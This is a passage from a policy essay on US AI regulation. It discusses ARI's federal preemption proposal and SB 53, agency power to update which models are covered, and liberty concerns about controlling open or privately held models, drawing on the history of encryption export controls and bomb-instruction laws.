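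ARI's blueprint offers a better approach. A company that complies with federal law would also satisfy a state requirement, but only where the federal duty covers the same conduct and protects the public at least as well. A state's baseline duties for small developers would remain in force, because no federal duty would cover them. Large companies would still avoid doing the same work twice.

Copying SB 53 unchanged into federal law would also make its definitions harder to update. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California's legislature passes hundreds of separate bills a year and can probably update the definitions when necessary, while Congress can take years to act even when most members agree. ARI therefore wants a federal agency to have the power to change which models and developers the law covers. A power to list capabilities would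 be narrower, since the agency could extend coverage only after confirming a particular danger.

The most serious objection is that rules for cheap models could lead to controls on what people may keep on their own computers, which Ball and Ramakrishnan see as a threat to personal liberty. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Officials had viewed encryption mainly as a tool for criminals, but court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and it now protects online shopping and banking.

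That history is a good reason to leave private possession out of the baseline duties. It is also a reason for caution about duties on publication, because the programmer was investigated for releasing software. Requiring a test before release can amount to a ban on open models, an issue that also arose in the dispute over Amodei's testing proposal. The agency should therefore list a capability only when the harm would be severe enough to justify keeping some models unpublished.

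For individuals, the law could instead punish deliberate misuse. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. A similar rule for AI would cover someone who knowingly supplied a dangerous model to a terrorist, but not a student who kept one out of curiosity.

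It would also miss a person who secretly trained or altered a model and planned an attack alone. Finding that person through AI law would require the government to monitor private computers. Screening DNA orders and patching software would give some protection without that monitoring, though only against attackers who needed to order DNA or exploit a known flaw.
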